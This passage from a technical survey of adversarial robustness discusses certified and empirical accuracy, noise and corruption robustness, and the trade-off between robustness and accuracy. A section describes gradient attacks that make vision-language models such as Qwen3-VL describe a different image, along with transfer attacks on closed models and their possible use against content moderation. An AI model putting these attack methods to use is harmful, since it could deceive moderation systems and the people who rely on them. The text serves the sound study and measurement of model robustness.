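Sun, Huang and colleagues suggest retraining a network on the adversarial examples a test suite finds, but they give no results for this. Adversarial training does much the same thing throughout training, and in Carlini and colleagues' exact measurements it roughly quadrupled the average minimum distortion needed to fool the network.

Correcting a fixed list of failures is less reliable. We can repair the two-pixel network at (0.65, 0.65) by raising the constant in its margin from 0.1 to 0.21. The margin at that image becomes 0.01, so the old test passes, but the network still misclassifies (0.66, 0.66). The minimum ℓ∞ distortion grows only from 0.125 to 0.1525. The repair also raises the margin of every other image by 0.11, so some images that belong to the other class now get the wrong label.

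Old failures can also return, as they did when Zhou and colleagues trained networks for SoundnessBench, so a developer should keep them in the test suite. However, passing them is weak evidence of robustness once the network has trained on them. Retraining also changes which images activate each unit, so the developer has to measure coverage and search for failures again.

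## What the measurements say about a classifier's reliability

The most robust image classifiers still fail on many test images under small perturbations, and networks trained to be easy to certify also misclassify many unaltered images. How much these errors matter in practice depends on which images the classifier is given, which a robustness test doesn't measure.

### Certified accuracy

The six networks behind the 2026 competition's certified-training benchmark give a recent picture of what verifiers can certify. Konstantin Kaulen trained them with MTL-IBP, whose loss combines the result of an attack with a bound from interval arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues list their accuracies and the timeouts from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images each, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column follows from these figures, because an image that timed out may or may not be robust:

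| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49% to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60% to 35.92% |
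| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81% to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35% to 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but it may still be the more robust of the two, depending on the 1,433 images that timed out. Across all six networks, 2,994 images timed out, which at 1,000 seconds each comes to about 35 days of computing.

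At a perturbation bound of 8/255, the verifier reached a definite answer for nearly every image, so a better verifier would hardly change the result. The normal network misclassifies 43% of the images before any perturbation and has adversarial examples for another 20%.

### Empirical accuracy

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the AutoAttack results for all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench's four rankings. The table shows the most robust network in each, along with the average for the ranking:

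| Data and budget | Networks | Standard accuracy of the best | Robust accuracy of the best | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 76.36% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 46.69% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training. If AutoAttack is weak against it, all four figures are too high.

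In late 2020 the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at 8/255, so the record rose by about nine percentage points in four years. The newest network in Bunzel's collection dates from 2024. That could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have stopped submitting networks, and the ranking alone isn't enough to determine which.

### Comparing the two figures

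On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best empirical figure is 75.28% and the best certified figure in the table above is 35.49%. These figures describe different networks, so the 40-point gap between them doesn't measure the uncertainty about either one. The certified network's robust accuracy is known to within 1.34 points. For the RobustBench leader, 75.28% is an upper bound with no lower bound, so it is consistent with any robust accuracy from zero up to that figure.

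The leader is probably still much more robust than the certified network. AutoAttack found failures on 18.3% of the images, not counting those the network already misclassified without an attack. If it missed 43% of the vulnerable images, as plain PGD did in the worst of Tjeng and colleagues' exact comparisons, the leader's robust accuracy would be about 61%, still far above 36.83%. This estimate may be too high, because the 43% comes from a small MNIST network and miss rates may be higher on large ones.

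Much of the difference therefore probably comes from making the network easy to verify. Certified training keeps the bounds tight, and networks with tight bounds seem to classify less accurately. A user who needs a guarantee for individual images has to accept this lower accuracy. The RobustBench leader is a better choice for someone who only wants fewer successful attacks, although a new attack could lower its measured robust accuracy.

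Cinà and colleagues found that the empirical figure also depends on which software library runs the attack. The ranking of networks can change with the budget.

### Vision-language models

Many applications now use vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. Because these models have no fixed list of labels, a test has to define failure differently than it would for a classifier. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) used gradient search with full access to Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL to try to make each model describe a different image from the one it received.

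Such a model converts the image into a sequence of vectors called tokens, one for each small block of pixels. The attack takes a target image of the same size and adjusts the source image's pixels until each token points in nearly the same direction as the target's token for the same block. The researchers then asked the model separate questions about the altered image. They counted the replacement as complete only if the model's answers named the target's main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source's object was present.

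| ℓ∞ budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: says target is present | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: says target is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At a perturbation limit of 16/255, attacks on Qwen3-VL completely replaced the content in 72% of 469 image pairs. Video was more vulnerable. At 1/255, where each pixel value can change by only one step, 35.9% of video attacks on Qwen3-VL replaced the content completely.

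We can't subtract these rates from 100% and compare the result with the RobustBench figures, because making a model swap one chosen object for another is much harder than making it give any wrong answer. Robust accuracy in the usual sense is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

An older attack that used PGD to force a particular text answer stayed at around 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, and another older attack never achieved a complete replacement. Testing with only these two attacks would have made Qwen3-VL seem much more robust than it is.

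The same doubt applies to differences between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success rates above 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets, but only about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be unusually robust, or the search may have failed. Athalye and colleagues list a success rate that doesn't rise with the budget as one sign of a failed search.

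Outsiders have no access to a closed model's gradients, so they build a perturbation on another model and try it on the closed one. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that small GPT-5 models resisted such transferred attacks better than small GPT-4.1 models. This is weak evidence of robustness, because transferred attacks miss failures that a gradient search on the model itself would find.

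Certified figures for models of this kind seem far off. Even on the 2026 competition's tiny CIFAR-10 transformers, the best verifier left 77 of 200 problems unsolved with perturbations of up to 1/255.

### From a nearby failure to a failure rate

Ordinary test accuracy is almost useless for judging robustness. In RobustBench's 2020 ranking, two published defences had test accuracies of 91.03% and 91.10%, but under AutoAttack their accuracies fell to 0.00% and 65.87%, respectively.

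A nearby adversarial example also says little about how often a classifier will fail in use. Random noise shows why. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a linear classifier, whose errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary (a half-space). Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. If the error rate is μ, the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore

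d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23.

The noise is much longer than the distance to the nearest error, because every pixel value adds to its length. Its length is typically σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. This is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, and about 39 for an ImageNet image, with 150,528 values. The ImageNet figure is 167 times the distance to the nearest error. A classifier can therefore classify images correctly under 99% of heavy random perturbations and still have an adversarial example too small to see. This doesn't happen with only two pixels. The two-pixel network's nearest failure is at a distance of 0.158, slightly more than the typical length of noise of this strength, 0.14.

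Reading the formula in the other direction shows what a minimum distortion leaves open. Keep the nearest error at 0.23 and vary the noise:

| Noise per pixel value (σ) | Error rate | Typical noise length at ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6 in a million | 19 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 39 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 78 |

A classifier with a given minimum distortion can have a negligible or a serious error rate, depending on the noise. Errors are rarer if the misclassified inputs fill less than a half-space than if they fill a whole one.

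Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

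The fit is looser for individual images. The classifier labeled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph (σ = 0.08) as "miniature poodle", which predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But when any wrong class counted, PGD found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

### Noise, blur, fog and compression

If adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are so closely linked, training against small perturbations should also help with ordinary image corruptions. Ford and colleagues tested this on a standard benchmark of 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity. They compared a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one and a third network trained on noisy images.

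Adversarial training and training on noise both raised the average accuracy. Adversarial training helped more with blur, and training on noise helped more with noise, but both made the network worse in fog and at low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the adversarially trained network was right on 55.3% of the images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Training an ImageNet network on noise also raised its accuracy in Gaussian noise, from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it in fog, from 60.0% to 54.0%.

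Robustness within a norm therefore predicts performance under some natural changes but not others. A plausible reason is that fog and low contrast change all the pixels together, while noise changes each pixel independently, as an ℓ∞ budget allows. Ford and colleagues say the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise, and they leave it unresolved. Their networks date from 2019, and today's may behave differently.

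A barely visible change to an image can make a classifier fail even when no attacker chose it. The public version of the ImageNet benchmark stores its images as JPEG files, which adds faint compression artefacts that people can hardly see. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the network trained on noise was right 57% of the time when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% of the time on the compressed files. In one example, its answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine".

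Testing a network on noisy images can also expose bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that rely on making gradients useless to an attacker, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. The test needs no gradients and very little computation. However, an effective defence can also fail it, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small perturbations but does no better in noise than an undefended network.

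### Why small perturbations work

Researchers have explained adversarial examples in several ways, which fit together better than their advocates sometimes suggest.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up. The half-space calculation describes the same effect in terms of noise.

The geometric explanation doesn't assume linearity, because it rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for sets of any shape. If a network misclassifies a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Errors are farthest away when they form a half-space. For any network with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy ImageNet images lie within 0.23 of an error.

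According to the theorem, a classifier can push its errors farther from noisy images only by making fewer errors. Ford and colleagues measured five networks and found them already near the theoretical limit. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit of adversarial training came with lower error rates on noisy images. The theorem doesn't cover the clean photographs that most robustness tests start from. For those, the half-space is only an approximation, though it happens to fit.

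The first two explanations leave out what the network is responding to. In the third, it responds to patterns in the image that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed CIFAR-10 training images until a network assigned each one a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the images with those classes. About nine in ten of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly. The perturbations must have contained patterns useful for recognising real photographs, even though people don't notice them.

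Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied where errors lie in an artificial image task with a known correct boundary between the classes. With practically unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were close to that boundary, on images that people also found difficult. Adversarial examples occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers allowed only perturbed images that the task could have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and those that remained were also close to the boundary.

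This suggests that most adversarial examples are images of a kind the network never saw in training. Training on noisy images, which covers more of these unfamiliar images, had a similar effect. It is hard to say whether the result carries over to photographs, because nobody can list the images a camera could have produced.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

If fragile patterns help a network classify ordinary images, a network that ignores them should do worse on those images. Bunzel credits Tsipras and others with the analysis that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy can be inherent in the data.

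Suppose each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 and contains one strong value and 1,024 weak values. The strong value equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The weak values are centred on 0.1 for class +1 and on −0.1 for class −1, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The noise in their average has a standard deviation of 1/32, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.93% of the time. But a perturbation of 0.2 per value can move the average for class +1 from 0.1 to −0.1, and the average for class −1 the other way, which reduces accuracy to 0.07%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is 95% accurate with or without the perturbation.

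No classifier can achieve both results. After the attack, an input of class +1 with a correct strong value looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 with an incorrect strong value, so a classifier that labels the unaltered input correctly must mislabel the attacked one. Given the probabilities of these cases, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

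Photographs needn't be like this. People recognise them without relying on such weak patterns, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust. Current networks still pay a price, which Bunzel measured by comparing defended networks with undefended ones. The right-hand column uses only the 90 defended networks for which Bunzel found the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture:

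| Data and budget | Average gap to the best undefended network | Average gap to the same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 7.7 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 29.5 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points |

Bunzel also gives averages that include approximate matches, but the CIFAR-100 average looks unreliable. The stated gap of 20.21 points for the top network implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the substitute architecture's accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10.

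Defenses now reduce accuracy on unaltered images less than they used to. In 2019, defended ImageNet networks averaged 62.56% accuracy on these images, 25 points below the best undefended network of the time. In 2024 they averaged 77.35%, and the gap was under 14 points.

Whether a defended network is worth its lower accuracy on unaltered images depends on what share of the images an attacker controls. The most robust CIFAR-10 network has 93.60% accuracy on unaltered images and 75.28% under attack, while the best undefended one has 99.50% and presumably close to zero. If all errors are equally bad, the defended network makes fewer of them once attackers supply more than about 7% of the images. For the certified network, whose corresponding accuracies are 57.19% and 35.49%, the threshold is about 54%. Few users face that many attacks, so a certified classifier of this quality makes sense only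 where a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, or where the classifier can pass uncertain images to a person.

### Larger networks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger networks fail less often. Its formula for the average failure rate, in per cent, is

141.18 − 13.39·log₁₀(number of parameters),

so a network with ten times as many parameters fails about 13 points less often. Rates ranged from nearly 50% for small networks such as ResNet-50 to under 15% for the largest, DINOv2-G.

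Despite the title, that average covers random perturbations, masks, inserted objects, standard corruptions and artistic renderings, none of which is a gradient search. The formula is good evidence that larger models handle damaged and unusual images better, but not that they better withstand worst-case perturbations. In *On Success and Simplicity*, one established transferred attack succeeded in 64.7% of cases against a Qwen2.5-VL model with 3 billion parameters and 66.6% against one with 7 billion. Among the certified networks, extra width raised certified accuracy slightly on TinyImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-10, and it left more images undecided at the smaller budgets.

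### Would anyone attack this way?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues objected that tests limited to small-norm perturbations don't model a realistic attacker. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and has no reason to keep every pixel within 8/255 of the original. Ford and colleagues add that a classifier that fails on ordinary corrupted images is already insecure, because an attacker can use one of those images.

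The objection is strong for road signs and cameras, where an attacker can't set individual pixels. It is weaker for files, because someone who uploads a picture to a site that moderates content with a vision-language model controls every pixel value and may want the picture to look normal to other people. Zhang and colleagues' results at 4/255 are directly relevant to that case, although they haven't shown that their perturbations survive the compression or resizing that a site may apply, or work without access to the model.

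Defenders of norm-bounded tests mostly don't claim that the tests model an attacker. RobustBench calls this kind of robustness the best studied and points to its uses in areas such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret. The better argument is that the tests set a minimum standard. A classifier meant to agree with people should give the same label to two images that look the same to a person, even if nobody would exploit the difference. The JPEG accident supports this argument, since it shows that barely visible changes can cause errors without an attacker. A norm also makes the requirement exact enough to prove or refute, which nobody can yet do for "any change that a person would ignore".

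Developers can safely use a minimum as long as they don't treat it as the goal. The adversarially trained network that lost 30 points at low contrast had improved on the norm-bounded test. A buyer comparing the two networks using that test alone would have chosen the one that was worse for a foggy road. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone proposing a defence also report its accuracy under a range of corruptions, which is much easier to measure than robust accuracy.
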